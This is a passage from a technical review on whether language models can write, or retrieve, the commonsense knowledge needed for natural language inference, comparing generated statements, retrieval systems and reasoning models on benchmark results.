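These arguments depend on words like "if" and "or" rather than on facts about the world, so they are not evidence that reasoning models neglect commonsense knowledge. But favouring strict logic would lower a model's score on MNLI, where annotators labelled what a reader would naturally conclude. This could be one reason Grok 4.7 did worse on MNLI than on ANLI. Comparing its wrong answers with the full spread of human labels, as Madaan and colleagues did for Llama, would help show whether it was reasoning badly or applying a stricter standard than the annotators.

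## Can a large language model write the missing knowledge for itself?

A large language model may have stored the knowledge that people who have been shot are usually in pain, and still label the grin pair "neutral" because it did not use that knowledge. One remedy is to have the model write down the relevant background before it chooses a label. It first reads the premise and the hypothesis and writes a general sentence, such as "people who have been shot usually show distress". A second prompt then contains the pair together with this generated statement, k:

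Step 1: k ~ P(k | premise, hypothesis)

Step 2: label = argmax P(label | premise, hypothesis, k)

When the same model writes a knowledge statement and then uses it to judge entailment, the statement adds no information beyond what is already in the model's weights, so it can help only by making stored knowledge easier to use. A false or misleading statement can also do harm, because the model reasons from it.

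### Origins in question answering

Researchers first tried this on multiple-choice commonsense questions. *Unsupervised Commonsense Question Answering with Self-Talk* (Shwartz, West and colleagues, 2020) presents self-talk, a method in which a language model generates clarifying questions and then answers them. In one problem, only one of two graduates, Brett and Ian, had done an internship, and the system must choose which of them took longer to find a job. The system supplies the opening "What is the purpose of", and the model completes it with "the internship?" and answers that the purpose is to help people find jobs. These answers serve as clarifications. A scoring model scores each answer option with each clarification, and the system picks the option from the best-scoring pair.

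Shwartz and colleagues compared clarifications from several language models with those from COMET, ConceptNet and a Google collection of phrases up to five words long. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, relative to using no clarification.

| Dataset | COMET | ConceptNet | Google phrases | GPT2-XL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COPA (causes and effects) | +10.3 | +6.9 | +7.5 | +7.8 |
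| CommonsenseQA (general) | +0.4 | −3.2 | −0.3 | −3.7 |
| MC-TACO (time) | +1.9 | +3.4 | +3.5 | +2.9 |
| Social IQa (social situations) | +2.7 | +1.2 | +1.5 | +2.2 |
| PIQA (physical tasks) | +3.8 | +4.1 | +4.4 | +4.0 |
| WinoGrande (filling in who or what) | 0.0 | 0.0 | −0.1 | +0.1 |

The choice of dataset mattered more than the choice of source. Surprisingly, bare phrases did about as well as sentences from GPT2-XL. A check by crowdworkers may explain this. They judged clarifications, from all the sources, that had turned a wrong answer into a right one. They rated about 60% of those they could understand as true and only 40% as helpful. Shwartz and colleagues suggest that an unhelpful clarification can still raise the right option's score by adding related words, which a bare phrase can do too.

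Liu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Generated Knowledge Prompting for Commonsense Reasoning*, replaced the fixed question openings with five worked examples. Each example pairs a question with a statement that makes the reasoning explicit without giving the answer. If the question is how many wings a penguin has, the statement should be that birds have two wings and a penguin is a bird, not that penguins have two wings. GPT-3 then writes up to 20 statements for each new question. A second model answers the question once with each statement and once with none, and the system keeps the answer with the highest probability in any run.

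On NumerSense, a test of everyday numbers, adding general statements from GPT-3 raised the accuracy of T5, a language model from Google, from 67.5% to 78.0%. Giving T5 direct answers from GPT-3 instead raised it to 73.0%. Direct answers helped more on CommonsenseQA, where they raised T5's accuracy from 39.9% to 51.8%, compared with 47.3% for statements and 45.4% for self-talk. The statements barely helped a version of T5 already fine-tuned for question answering, which scored 85.2% on CommonsenseQA without them and 85.3% with them.

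GPT-3 also gained 9 points on NumerSense from statements it had written itself, so the model that uses the statements does not have to be weaker than the model that writes them. The model that writes them does need to be fairly large. Statements from a GPT-3 model with 6.7 billion parameters gave T5 about half the gain of those from the full model, and statements from a model with 1.3 billion gave no significant gain. Two experts rated 83% of the statements that had changed T5's answer, for better or worse, as true and 72% as helpful.

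### Generated statements for entailment pairs

Jayaweera and colleagues applied the two steps to NLI. They tested Llama-3.1-70B and gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in 2025, on 2,000 pairs from SNLI and 2,000 from ANLI. The first prompt asks the model to state the commonsense knowledge needed to understand how the premise relates to the hypothesis. The second includes that statement and asks for a label. They ran the procedure five times per pair and averaged the results. For comparison, a third prompt asks for a label and a one-sentence explanation without providing a statement. A selective version uses a statement only if another language model, acting as a judge, rates it as very helpful. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

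| Dataset and model | No statement | Every statement | Only statements rated helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI, Llama | 69.53 | 65.94 | 73.41 |
| SNLI, gpt-oss | 76.84 | 79.17 | 85.34 |
| ANLI, Llama | 63.25 | 63.84 | 67.12 |
| ANLI, gpt-oss | 68.61 | 66.77 | 73.46 |

Adding every statement lowered accuracy in two of the four settings, and the small rise for Llama on ANLI is within the variation between runs. Accuracy for each label changed much more than overall accuracy. The next table shows accuracy without statements and with every statement.

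| Dataset and model | Entailment | Contradiction | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI, Llama | 96.00 → 98.32 | 53.41 → 65.59 | 57.13 → 31.53 |
| SNLI, gpt-oss | 86.32 → 93.52 | 47.53 → 69.01 | 95.78 → 73.86 |
| ANLI, Llama | 73.31 → 85.37 | 63.34 → 65.81 | 51.39 → 36.91 |
| ANLI, gpt-oss | 65.75 → 80.20 | 63.90 → 76.04 | 76.06 → 42.96 |

In every setting, the models did better on entailment and contradiction and much worse on neutral pairs. On SNLI, gpt-oss got about 190 more entailment and contradiction pairs right, combined, and about 145 fewer neutral pairs.

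In one of the pairs that improved, the premise describes a person in orange clothing resting above a metro entrance, and the hypothesis is that someone is standing near a metro station. The published label is entailment. Without a statement, the model answered "neutral", and its explanation was that the person is above the entrance and not near it. With the generated statement that anyone resting beside or over a metro entrance is probably close to a station, it answered "entailment". But this statement is hardly general knowledge, because it nearly repeats the inference, which Liu and colleagues told their writers to avoid. The first step had therefore more or less determined the label.

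In one pair, the model's own statement made its prediction worse. The premise describes a woman standing behind a girl and helping her with an experiment, and the hypothesis is that a mother is helping her child. Without a statement, the model correctly answered "neutral", but it switched to "entailment" after writing that a mother is "typically a woman who helps her child". The statement is true, but the model applied it in reverse, as if a woman who helps a girl must be her mother, when many women who help girls with experiments are teachers.

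A true statement can also override the premise. An ANLI premise about obtaining a birth certificate in Connecticut defines immediate family as parents, guardians, grandparents or spouse, and the hypothesis is that immediate family includes siblings. The model correctly answered "contradiction" without added knowledge, but changed its answer to "neutral" when given the statement that siblings typically count as immediate family. Stored knowledge again conflicts with the premise, but here it is written into the prompt.

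A right answer also doesn't always show that the model applied the statement soundly. In another ANLI pair, a Canadian doctor prescribed drugs used in two suicides in 1996 and was convicted in 1998. The premise adds that Jack Kevorkian was convicted of assisting a suicide in 1999, and the hypothesis is that Kevorkian's actions influenced the Canadian. The model wrote that nobody can be influenced by actions that come after their own, and changed its answer from "neutral" to "contradiction", the published label. But 1999 is the date of Kevorkian's conviction, and he had been helping people to die since 1990.

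### Why neutral pairs suffer

Jayaweera and colleagues conclude that the models are biased towards "neutral" when they lack context, and that statements help to overcome this bias. *Reasoning Error from Known Fact* (2026) provides some independent evidence of such a bias. It reports that most of the SNLI errors of Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model without instruction training, were entailments or contradictions that it labelled neutral. The explanation also fits gpt-oss, which without statements correctly labelled 96% of neutral SNLI pairs but fewer than half of the contradictions. It fits Llama less well, because Llama already mislabelled 43% of the neutral pairs.

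A model that became less willing to answer "neutral" would produce the same pattern of gains and losses, whether or not it had learned anything from the statement. Asking for a statement could have this effect, because the request assumes that some piece of knowledge connects the two sentences. For a neutral pair there may be no such knowledge, but the model can usually write a connecting sentence anyway. *Making Implicit Premises Explicit in Logical Understanding of Enthymemes* (2026) used DeepSeek v3.2 to write the unstated premises of an argument, some meant to support the claim and others meant to contradict it or leave it open when combined with the given premise. If a model can write background for any of these outcomes, a plausible connecting sentence is poor evidence that the hypothesis follows.

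The wording of the prompts may also contribute. When the prompt includes a statement, the model chooses "entailment" if the premise "definitely supports" the hypothesis. When it doesn't, the hypothesis must be "definitely correct", which sounds stricter and may push borderline pairs towards neutral. Using the same wording in both prompts would remove this difference. Adding an irrelevant statement as a control would show how much any extra sentence shifts the answers.

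### The judge sees the correct label

The selective version avoids most of the damage to neutral pairs, and it raised accuracy by 8.5 points for gpt-oss on SNLI. The judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, rates how helpful each statement is from 1 to 10. If the rating reaches a threshold, the system uses the answer given with the statement. Otherwise, it uses the answer given without it. Jayaweera and colleagues chose the threshold on 500 pairs, and it was 9 in three of the settings and 8 for Llama on ANLI.

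However, the judge's prompt includes the correct label and an instruction to keep it in mind. For the mother-and-child pair, the correct label is neutral, so the judge may give a low rating to a statement that points towards entailment. If it does, the system uses the answer it gave without a statement, which is correct. The rating therefore passes information about the correct label to the system.

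Some arithmetic shows how much this could matter. Suppose a system ignored the quality of the statements altogether and used them on every pair whose correct label is entailment or contradiction, but never on neutral pairs. From the accuracies for each label, its overall score would be:

| Dataset and model | Selection by the judge | Selection by the label alone |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI, Llama | 73.4 | 74.1 |
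| SNLI, gpt-oss | 85.3 | 86.3 |
| ANLI, Llama | 67.1 | 68.7 |
| ANLI, gpt-oss | 73.5 | 77.7 |

Knowing whether a pair is neutral would therefore be enough to produce the whole gain, even if the judge could not tell a good statement from a bad one. The judge probably can to some extent, but these results do not show it. The selective scores are best read as an upper limit for this kind of judge. A deployed system would probably score lower, because its judge could not be shown the correct label. Jayaweera and colleagues acknowledge this, describing the ratings as an approximation to an oracle and saying that such signals are usually unavailable in practice.

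The same problem affects the paper's measure of factuality, which counts a statement as correct if its helpfulness rating is 9 or 10 and as wrong otherwise. The judge is never asked whether the statement is true. The sentence about siblings is true but would probably count as wrong, because it does not help the model reach "contradiction". On SNLI, 64% of gpt-oss's statements and 44% of Llama's counted as correct, and on ANLI, 57% and 38%. The paper concludes that Llama writes more incorrect statements than correct ones. But the measure combines truth, relevance and agreement with the correct label, so Llama's statements may be less useful than gpt-oss's without being mostly false.

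### Selecting statements without the answer

The obvious test is to delete the label from the judge's prompt and rerun the selection. Jayaweera and colleagues do not report this test, but others have built selectors that work without the label.

Liu and colleagues' rule keeps the most confident answer. On QASC, a set of school science questions, it scored 58.3%, two points more than averaging over all the statements. The rule has a weakness for NLI, because a misleading statement can make a model very confident. It would select the sentence about mothers if that sentence made the model more confident in "entailment" than it had been in "neutral" without it.

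Another option is to discard statements that are probably false. *Counterfactual Samples Constructing and Training for Commonsense Statements Estimation* (2024) trains a model to score how plausible a sentence is, and keeps GPT-3's statements only if they score above 0.5. A question-answering model averaged 58.4% across five commonsense datasets with no statements and 66.6% with all of them. Filtering raised the average to 68.7% with Vera, an earlier plausibility model, and to 70.6% with the new one. Most of the gain therefore came from adding the statements. The new filter builds on Flan-T5, whose training included all five datasets, so it might do worse on unfamiliar material.

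A plausibility filter would not solve the main problem on SNLI, since the sentence about mothers is plausible. The selector would have to detect when a true statement doesn't justify inferring the hypothesis from the premise. That is close to solving NLI itself, which may be why selection seems so effective when the judge already has the answer.

It may also be hard to predict whether a model's own knowledge will be good enough before the model writes it down. *Self-Routing RAG* (2025) describes a system that chooses between retrieving passages and writing out its own knowledge. In a pilot study with Llama-2-7B-Chat, writing the knowledge out first changed which source was preferable for 16% of the questions in one dataset and for over 30% in three others. The full system scored higher than one that always retrieved, while retrieving less often.

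### Does step-by-step reasoning replace the separate step?

Reasoning models write a long passage before they answer, so they may already be generating the statements they need. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, found that these models generate related facts when answering simple factual questions. Asked to name the tenth king of Nepal, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered incorrectly with reasoning off, but with reasoning on it listed the earlier kings and then answered correctly. The researchers extracted the facts from such passages, removed any that revealed the answer, and gave the rest to the same model with reasoning off. These facts improved its answers more than meaningless text of similar length did.

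Replacing the reasoning with meaningless text, "Let me think." repeated over and over, also raised accuracy, from 20.6% to 26.2% on one dataset and from 45.7% to 55.4% on the other. Gekhman and colleagues attribute this to the extra computation a model can do while processing more text. That extra computation could also explain part of the benefit of a generated statement.

False facts were as much of a risk in reasoning as in a separate statement. On SimpleQA-Verified, a set of hard factual questions, the final answer was right 41.4% of the time when every fact in the reasoning was correct, and 26.4% when at least one was wrong. Harder questions account for some of this difference, but a smaller gap remained when the researchers compared answers to the same question. In a simulation, using only reasoning whose facts had passed a check raised accuracy from 27.9% to 31.3%. The checker did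 not need the answer to the question, but it relied on web search, which is better suited to checking names and dates than commonsense knowledge, such as the fact that shooting victims rarely grin.

*Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence for NLI. It tested seven open reasoning models on pairs each labelled by 100 people, and compared each model's preferred label before and after reasoning. All seven became more accurate on SNLI and abductive NLI, but five got worse on MNLI. On SNLI, the smaller version of gpt-oss rose from 59.6% to 77.2%. Reasoning therefore seems to supply some of what a generated statement would, at least for everyday scenes and explanations of events. However, the starting scores may be artificially low because these models learned to answer only after reasoning.

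In the same study, the researchers gave one model's reasoning to another. The final label depended almost entirely on which model had written the reasoning, and very little on which model answered, probably because the reasoning usually ends by stating a conclusion. A general statement about metro stations leaves more for the answering model to work out, but the result is a warning that text in the prompt can determine the answer even when another model wrote it.

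These findings also matter for Jayaweera and colleagues' comparison. In their prompt without a statement, the label comes before the explanation, as in GPT-LF, so Llama could write something useful before answering only when it used a generated statement. A prompt with reasoning before the label would be a fairer baseline. The gpt-oss model is trained to reason before it answers, so it may have had some of this benefit both with and without a generated statement.

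Small models may gain from neither approach. *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding* (Shi, Bian and colleagues, 2025) tested Qwen1.5 models on Chinese language tasks, which did not include NLI. On average, reasoning before answering made the smaller models worse and the larger ones better. Even the 7-billion-parameter model fell from 67.3% to 62.9% accuracy on reading comprehension questions that require common sense when it reasoned first.

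The separate step may be most useful as a training exercise. In *From Storage to Access*, Ying, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave a model a question and a few related triples that were not enough to answer it. The model wrote the missing triples, a second model with fixed weights tried to answer with them, and the first model received a reward if the answer was right. The researchers then trained the first model to reason and answer directly. The table gives average accuracy for Qwen3-8B on the three question-answering datasets used in training and on four others.

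| Training | Method at test time | Training datasets | Other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning only | Reasoning | 32.3 | 39.6 |
| Writing triples only | Written triples | 33.2 | 36.2 |
| Writing triples, then reasoning | Written triples | 34.9 | 38.4 |
| Writing triples, then reasoning | Reasoning | 34.5 | 41.4 |

Training on both tasks gave the best results. After this training, writing the triples out separately made little difference on the familiar datasets, and on the others it did worse than reasoning. The method needs correct answers only during training, which is more practical than showing them to a judge at test time.

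A separate statement still has the advantage that people can check it before a model uses it. Toroghi, Moradi Kalarde and Sanner (2026), in *CommonWhy*, had GPT-5.1 write general rules, for example about when a traveller needs a visa, and kept only those that two reviewers both accepted. They took facts about particular people and places from Wikidata, a public knowledge graph, because language models too often invent such facts. Reviewing every statement would be impractical for a system that writes a new one for each pair, but a rule about visas can be checked once and applied to any number of travellers.

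## Does retrieved text supply commonsense?

When a model writes its own statements, it can only express what it has already stored. Retrieval can add new knowledge by searching a collection of text and giving the model the passages that seem most relevant. It now routinely supplies language models with recent, obscure or private facts, but commonsense is harder to supply this way. The clearest gains came from a collection that researchers built for this purpose, and nearly all the evidence comes from question answering, not entailment.

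### From a sentence pair to retrieved context

For an NLI pair, retrieval has four steps:

1. Form a query. It can contain the premise, the hypothesis, both, or a few keywords.
2. Search the collection. A keyword method such as BM25 scores each passage by the query words it contains, with more weight for rare words. A dense retriever compares vectors instead.
3. Choose passages. Many systems simply keep the five or ten with the best scores.
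4. Add them to the model's input, next to the premise and hypothesis.

A widely used dense retriever, Dense Passage Retrieval (DPR), has two BERT encoders, one for queries and one for documents. The score of a document d for a query q is the product of their vectors:

sim(q, d) = E_Q(q) · E_D(d)

The system can compute the document vectors in advance, so at search time it only has to encode the query and find the closest matches. A document can score highly for a query without sharing any words with it, but only if the encoders were trained on suitable examples.

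Such examples are easy to find for factual questions, because a passage that contains the answer is probably relevant. This doesn't work for NLI, because the answer is "entailment", "contradiction" or "neutral", and a useful passage almost never contains any of these words.

The query is also harder to write. A question like "What is the capital of Japan?" makes clear what is missing, but an NLI pair is two complete statements that don't directly show what connects them. For the grin pair, a search will mostly find text about other women in headscarves if the query is the premise, or reports of shootings if it is the hypothesis.

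### Premise or background?

In fact checking, the system starts with a claim and no premise. It searches for a passage and then judges whether that passage entails the claim, so the retrieved text becomes the premise. In ordinary NLI, the premise is fixed and retrieved text is only background:

Fact checking: label = f(passage, claim)

NLI with background: label = f(premise, hypothesis, passage)

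A passage that states the hypothesis is ideal for fact checking but can mislead an entailment model that uses it as background. For the premise "Google owns YouTube" and the hypothesis "Google bought YouTube", a search for the hypothesis will find reports of the purchase, and a model that relies on them will wrongly answer "entailment". Attestation bias produces the same error, but the fact comes from the model's weights instead of a search. A passage stating that companies also own products they built themselves would be more useful.

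Good results in fact checking are therefore weak evidence that retrieval can supply background knowledge. The difference between the two tasks is easy to miss because both can use the same entailment model and labels.

### Why the obvious is hard to find

Writers mostly tell readers things they don't already know, which on a familiar subject often means reporting the exception. A newspaper has more reason to describe a shooting survivor who left hospital smiling than one who was in pain, so a search may return evidence against what is usually true.

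A pair may also be worded differently from the fact needed to judge it. The three sentences in this table are invented examples of what a search for the grin pair might have to choose from.

| Sentence in the collection | Main words shared with the pair | Label it favours |
|---|---|---|
| "Bullet wounds hurt." | none | contradiction |
| "The woman, shot in March, left hospital with a grin." | woman, shot, grin | neutral |
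| "The woman was shot in a green headscarf, and her grin fills the frame." | woman, shot, green, headscarf, grin | entailment |

The last sentence is a photographer's caption, in which "shot" means "photographed". BM25 would rank it first and give the sentence about bullet wounds a score of zero. A dense retriever could learn that bullet wounds are relevant to someone being shot, but it might still rank the caption higher, since the caption describes nearly the same scene as the premise.

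A third difficulty is that most passages describe particular people and events, while judging an entailment pair requires a generalisation. Many passages together may support a generalisation that appears in none of them. In 2013, Narisawa, Watanabe and colleagues applied this idea to numbers in entailment problems, where a system may need to know whether three billion is a large number of people to face a water shortage. They extracted numbers and their contexts from the web. One of their two methods estimates the distribution of numbers in a given context, so it doesn't need a page that states which values are large.

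A language model can generalise in this way from the many texts in its pretraining data, but five or ten passages are too few to estimate what usually happens, especially when they were retrieved for their similarity to an unusual pair.

### Searching with words that people highlighted

Nguyen and Hatua (2024) avoided the problem of choosing keywords in an NLI experiment by using the words that people had already highlighted in e-SNLI to retrieve background from ConceptNet and Google's search summaries. Jayaweera, Yanqui and Dorr (2025) object in *Filling the Gap* that the method relies on manual labelling. A more serious problem is that the highlights also reveal information about the correct answer.

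Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, in *e-SNLI* (2018), showed each annotator the sentence pair and its label. The annotator first highlighted the words essential to the label, then wrote an explanation using them. The rules for highlighting depended on the label.

| Label | Where the annotator had to highlight words |
|---|---|
| Entailment | at least one word in the premise |
| Contradiction | at least one word in each sentence |
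| Neutral | in the hypothesis only |

A pair is neutral exactly when no word in its premise is highlighted. A system that used only this rule could label every neutral pair correctly and guess between the other two labels. On a dataset with equal numbers of each label, it would score about 67%, twice the score from guessing alone, without any commonsense. A system that keeps the search results for the two sentences separate could learn the same rule, because neutral pairs would have no results for the premise.

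Pooling the keywords from both sentences would hide much of this signal but still show the system which words matter. That information is valuable in itself, as Wang, Li and Zeng found when they gave their graph model the two differing words.

The experiment would be fairer with a baseline that had the same highlights but no retrieved text, to show how much the highlights contribute on their own. It would also be fairer to train the system on the highlights and then have it predict keywords for new pairs from the sentences alone, as it would have to in ordinary use.

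### A collection built for commonsense

To address the shortage of text that states commonsense, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2022) assembled over 20 million short documents, most of them single sentences, in *Retrieval Augmentation for Commonsense Reasoning*. The collection has three parts. The first is human-written and includes ATOMIC, Wiktionary definitions and Open Mind Common Sense (OMCS), a crowdsourced set of everyday facts, such as that a goat has four legs. The second is training data from 19 commonsense benchmarks, including abductive NLI. The third and largest is lightly filtered statements from the web.

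They also needed examples to train the retriever for their system, RACo. For multiple-choice questions, they paired each question with an explanation that annotators had written. For example, they paired "Where do people go to pray?" with "People go to a church to pray". For tasks in which the model writes a sentence, they used the correct sentence as the document to find. They used the documents for other questions in the same training batch as examples of wrong matches.

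The next table shows how often, in per cent, the top five results included the right explanation or fact. CommonsenseQA contains everyday questions, and OpenBookQA contains elementary science questions.

| Retriever | CommonsenseQA | OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|
| DPR trained on Wikipedia questions | 4.4 | 28.4 |
| BM25 | 46.3 | 50.2 |
| DPR trained on commonsense | 61.7 | 75.2 |

Training on factual questions transferred very badly to everyday ones, where the Wikipedia version found less than a tenth as many explanations as keyword matching did. The best retriever's figures probably overstate how well it would do on NLI, because this test looks for a sentence that annotators had matched to each question, and such a sentence may not exist for most NLI pairs.

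RACo's answering model is a version of T5 that reads the question with each of ten documents separately, then attends to all ten when it produces the answer. The table gives accuracy in per cent for T5 alone, the same design with BM25 as the retriever, and RACo.

| Test | T5 alone | With BM25 | RACo |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 70.1 | 74.1 | 75.8 |
| OpenBookQA | 66.0 | 67.8 | 71.3 |
| CommonsenseQA 2.0 | 54.6 | 58.8 | 61.8 |
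| CREAK | 77.3 | 83.0 | 84.2 |

RACo also outperformed the knowledge-graph systems in the comparison, the best of which scored 74.2% on CommonsenseQA and 67.8% on OpenBookQA. On three of the four tests, keyword search accounted for more than half of the gain over T5, so a suitable collection seems to have mattered at least as much as a better retriever.

None of these tests is NLI. The last two are a form of fact checking, since they ask whether a claim is true and supply no premise. One claim in CommonsenseQA 2.0 is that a private college usually has fewer students than a public university. RACo retrieved statements that private schools are usually small and that universities are larger than most colleges, and answered correctly. Used as a premise, these statements nearly entail the claim. In an NLI pair, the system would have to retrieve them using a description of two particular institutions,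 then combine them with that description.

Yu and colleagues also varied the collection. The accuracies below are for the development sets.

| Documents available | Number (millions) | CommonsenseQA 2.0 | CREAK |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 53.8 | 77.3 |
| Written by people (OMCS, ATOMIC, Wiktionary) | 3.6 | 56.6 | 78.9 |
| Benchmark training data | 2.9 | 56.7 | 78.9 |
| Statements from the web | 14.6 | 56.9 | 82.8 |
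| All three | over 20 | 59.7 | 83.9 |

The web statements helped much more than either of the other two parts on CREAK, whose claims are about particular people, places and things. On the general claims of CommonsenseQA 2.0, the human-written facts did almost as well as four times as many web statements. This fits the idea that people write down facts about particular things unprompted but often write down general commonsense only when asked. The three parts also differ in size and style, so the comparison is only suggestive.

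A training example retrieved from the benchmark data may help because it contains a relevant fact, or because it resembles the test question and shows how to answer it. Yu and colleagues do not separate these two effects.

On the task of writing a sentence from a set of given words, adding more documents improved output quality at first, but quality then levelled off or fell, depending on the measure. Yu and colleagues suggest that longer result lists contain more irrelevant text. ExBERT also worked best with a moderate number of triples.

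Yu and colleagues did not test RACo on abductive NLI, although the collection contains training data from that task. It would be a good test of retrieved background, since both observations are given and the documents include ATOMIC's statements about causes and effects. Paul and Frank had already improved RoBERTa's accuracy on the task with inferences from COMET, so comparing RACo with their method would show whether retrieving a statement works better than generating one.

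Training a similar retriever for standard NLI should be possible, because e-SNLI has an explanation for every pair. One explanation, that holding a stick "implies using hands so it is not empty-handed", is the kind of thing people rarely write unless asked. But adding these explanations to the collection would be risky. Camburu and colleagues trained a classifier to predict the label from the explanation alone, and it was right 96.8% of the time. Explanations for neutral pairs often include phrases such as "does not imply", so a retrieved explanation of a similar pair could suggest a label even if it contained no useful fact. Using the explanations only to train the retriever would avoid most of this problem.

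### How pretraining changes the value of retrieval

RACo's T5 had stored far less than today's large models have. One might expect retrieval to matter less as models learn more in pretraining. Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *To Memorize or to Retrieve*, tested this by training models of six sizes, from 30 million to 3 billion parameters, on varying amounts of web text. They then compared the models with and without five retrieved passages on nine question-answering and multiple-choice benchmarks. They summarised the results with a formula:

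gain = C · N^−δ · (S / 10)^−ζ · log(1 + η · R)

The gain is the reduction in perplexity, which is higher when the model assigns the correct answer a lower probability. N is the number of parameters in billions, S is the number of pretraining tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter, and R is the size of the collection in billions of tokens. Singh and colleagues estimated the other four numbers separately for each benchmark. Smaller models gain more from retrieval if δ is positive, and models with less pretraining for their size gain more if ζ is positive.

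Both were positive on seven of the nine benchmarks, as one would expect if retrieval makes up for missing knowledge. The two exceptions were CommonsenseQA and StrategyQA, whose yes/no questions involve unstated steps, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. On OpenBookQA, δ is 0.73, so tripling model size while keeping S the same multiplies the gain by 3^−0.73, or about 0.45. On CommonsenseQA, δ is −0.43, and the same change multiplies the gain by about 1.6. Perhaps larger models are better at connecting a passage to a question that the passage doesn't directly answer, but the experiment does not test this explanation.

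For accuracy, however, larger and more heavily pretrained models gained more from retrieval on all six multiple-choice benchmarks where Singh and colleagues could fit the formula. Retrieval made the correct answer more likely for the small models, but it apparently did less to raise that answer above the other options. Since an entailment model also has to choose one option from a few, accuracy is the better guide for NLI. By that measure, these results don't suggest that pretraining makes retrieval useless, at least up to 3 billion parameters. The leading models of 2026 are much larger, and the pattern may not hold for them.

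Much of what retrieval provided was not new to the models. For models with 728 million parameters or more, Singh and colleagues also built collections from the text the models had seen in pretraining. Retrieving from these collections still gave 72–92% of the gain from unseen text. Retrieval therefore seems to help partly in the same way as a generated statement, by adding to the input something the model has seen in pretraining but might not use.

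The benefit varied widely even among tests of everyday knowledge. HellaSwag asks for the likeliest continuation of a short description, often of an ordinary scene, and is perhaps the closest of the nine to SNLI. Retrieval had almost no effect on it and sometimes made results worse. For a model with a billion parameters and ten pretraining tokens per parameter, the formula gives a perplexity gain about 1/200 of that on CommonsenseQA. This is probably because a web search can more easily find a passage on where people keep umbrellas than one on what a particular person in a particular scene will do next.

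Better queries might improve some of these results. On CommonsenseQA, retrieval worked better when the query included the correct answer, which shows that the search is part of the difficulty. A real system wouldn't know the correct answer, but it could search once for each answer option. Similarly, an entailment model could search for reasons the hypothesis might be true and reasons it might be false.

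### Chains of facts and irrelevant passages

A benchmark with "commonsense" in its name may test something else. *Benchmarking Chinese Commonsense Reasoning with a Multi-hop Reasoning Perspective* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents Chinese questions that each require three or six steps. For one question, a model must work out when a Russian scientist died, given only that he won the Nobel Prize in Physics in the year Vladimir Putin was first elected president. The steps are to find the year of the election (2000), the scientist (Zhores Alferov) and the year he died (2019).

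Every step in such a chain is a fact that an encyclopaedia would contain. You et al. required each step to have a specific, unchanging answer that a checker can verify. "People who have been shot are usually in pain" would not qualify. The benchmark mostly tests what Storks et al. call common knowledge, which is where retrieval should do best.

On 100 of the questions, turning on web search raised accuracy by an average of about 9.5 points across five systems (Doubao and two versions each of Kimi and Wenxin). Doubao gained a great deal, probably because it can search several times for one question, looking up each link in turn. Kimi and Wenxin gained less. Their searches often returned nothing relevant, and the models then declined to answer some questions they had answered correctly without search. Each system used its own built-in search tool, so the differences between them may come from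 the search engines as well as the models.

An entailment model cannot decline to answer, and the closest label is "neutral", which leaves the matter open. Irrelevant passages might therefore push a model towards "neutral", whereas the generated statements that Jayaweera and colleagues tested pushed models away from it. This is only a prediction, because You and colleagues did not test entailment. A study could easily check it by adding random passages to NLI pairs and counting how the labels change.

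### When retrieved text contradicts the premise

Relevant and accurate passages can also do harm, because an NLI premise counts as true even if it is false in reality, and a passage about the real world may conflict with it. *Improving Context Fidelity via Native Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined a similar conflict in question answering with the CofCA benchmark, which pairs questions with Wikipedia passages altered to contradict the facts. The correct answer is the one in the altered passage.

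The next table gives F1 scores, which measure how much an answer's words overlap with those of the correct answer. R1-Searcher and ReSearch are models trained to search the web while they reason, and CRAG uses web search to correct weak results. CARE, the researchers' own system, uses only the text it is given.

| Model | Unmodified | R1-Searcher | ReSearch | CRAG | CARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
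| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.1 | 45.3 | – | – | 61.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 58.4 | 43.6 | 47.3 | 56.0 | 64.6 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 64.4 | – | – | 52.0 | 67.8 |

In all five comparisons, the method with web search scored lower than the unmodified model, but on ordinary passages R1-Searcher and ReSearch had raised average scores by two to three points. The search may have found the true facts, and the model may have relied on them instead of the altered passage. CRAG also did worse on ordinary passages, so its low scores on CofCA may not come from conflicting information. R1-Searcher and ReSearch were also trained differently from the unmodified models, which could explain part of the drop.

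CARE trains a model to copy relevant sentences from the given text into its reasoning. It first learns the format from 7,739 examples and then improves through reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards good outputs:

reward = 0.7 · accuracy + 0.1 · format + 0.2 · retrieval

The model earns the retrieval part of the reward only if the sentences it marks as copied occur in the given text. This check is loose, since a copied sentence may be irrelevant, but including it raised the CofCA score from 57.3 to 60.6 for the 7B Qwen model trained on only the easier questions. Training without it left the model slightly worse than the unmodified version at following the altered passages. Adding harder questions brought the score to 64.6.

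CARE can't supply missing commonsense, because it draws only on the given text. It helps a model stick to the premise, which an entailment model that uses retrieved background also needs to do. For example, the ANLI premise from Connecticut leaves siblings out of its definition of immediate family. A search for "immediate family" would find many ordinary definitions that include them. These would be accurate and relevant, but they could mislead the model just as its own statement did. If CARE's reward applied only to the premise, a model could learn to quote the Connecticut definition before considering the others.

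## Which source helps or harms which kind of reasoning?

Most of these studies tested one source of knowledge on one kind of model, so their gains are hard to compare. Schuff and colleagues trained several entailment models on the same data, with knowledge from ConceptNet, COMET or GPT-2, and ran them on stress tests, which are NLI test sets that each isolate one difficulty. GPT-2 had the best overall score and was far better than the models built on BERT at recognising opposites, but it was among the worst at comparing numbers and at ignoring an irrelevant "not". COMET and ConceptNet had smaller effects, helping on one test and hurting on another.

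The comparison is from 2021, and tests from 2025 and 2026 suggest that several of its results apply only to the models of that time. It also leaves out retrieved context and statements generated for a particular pair. For generated statements, Jayaweera and her co-authors come closest to a breakdown by kind of reasoning. They report results by label, and the statements helped with entailment and contradiction but hurt neutral pairs.

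### The comparison on e-SNLI

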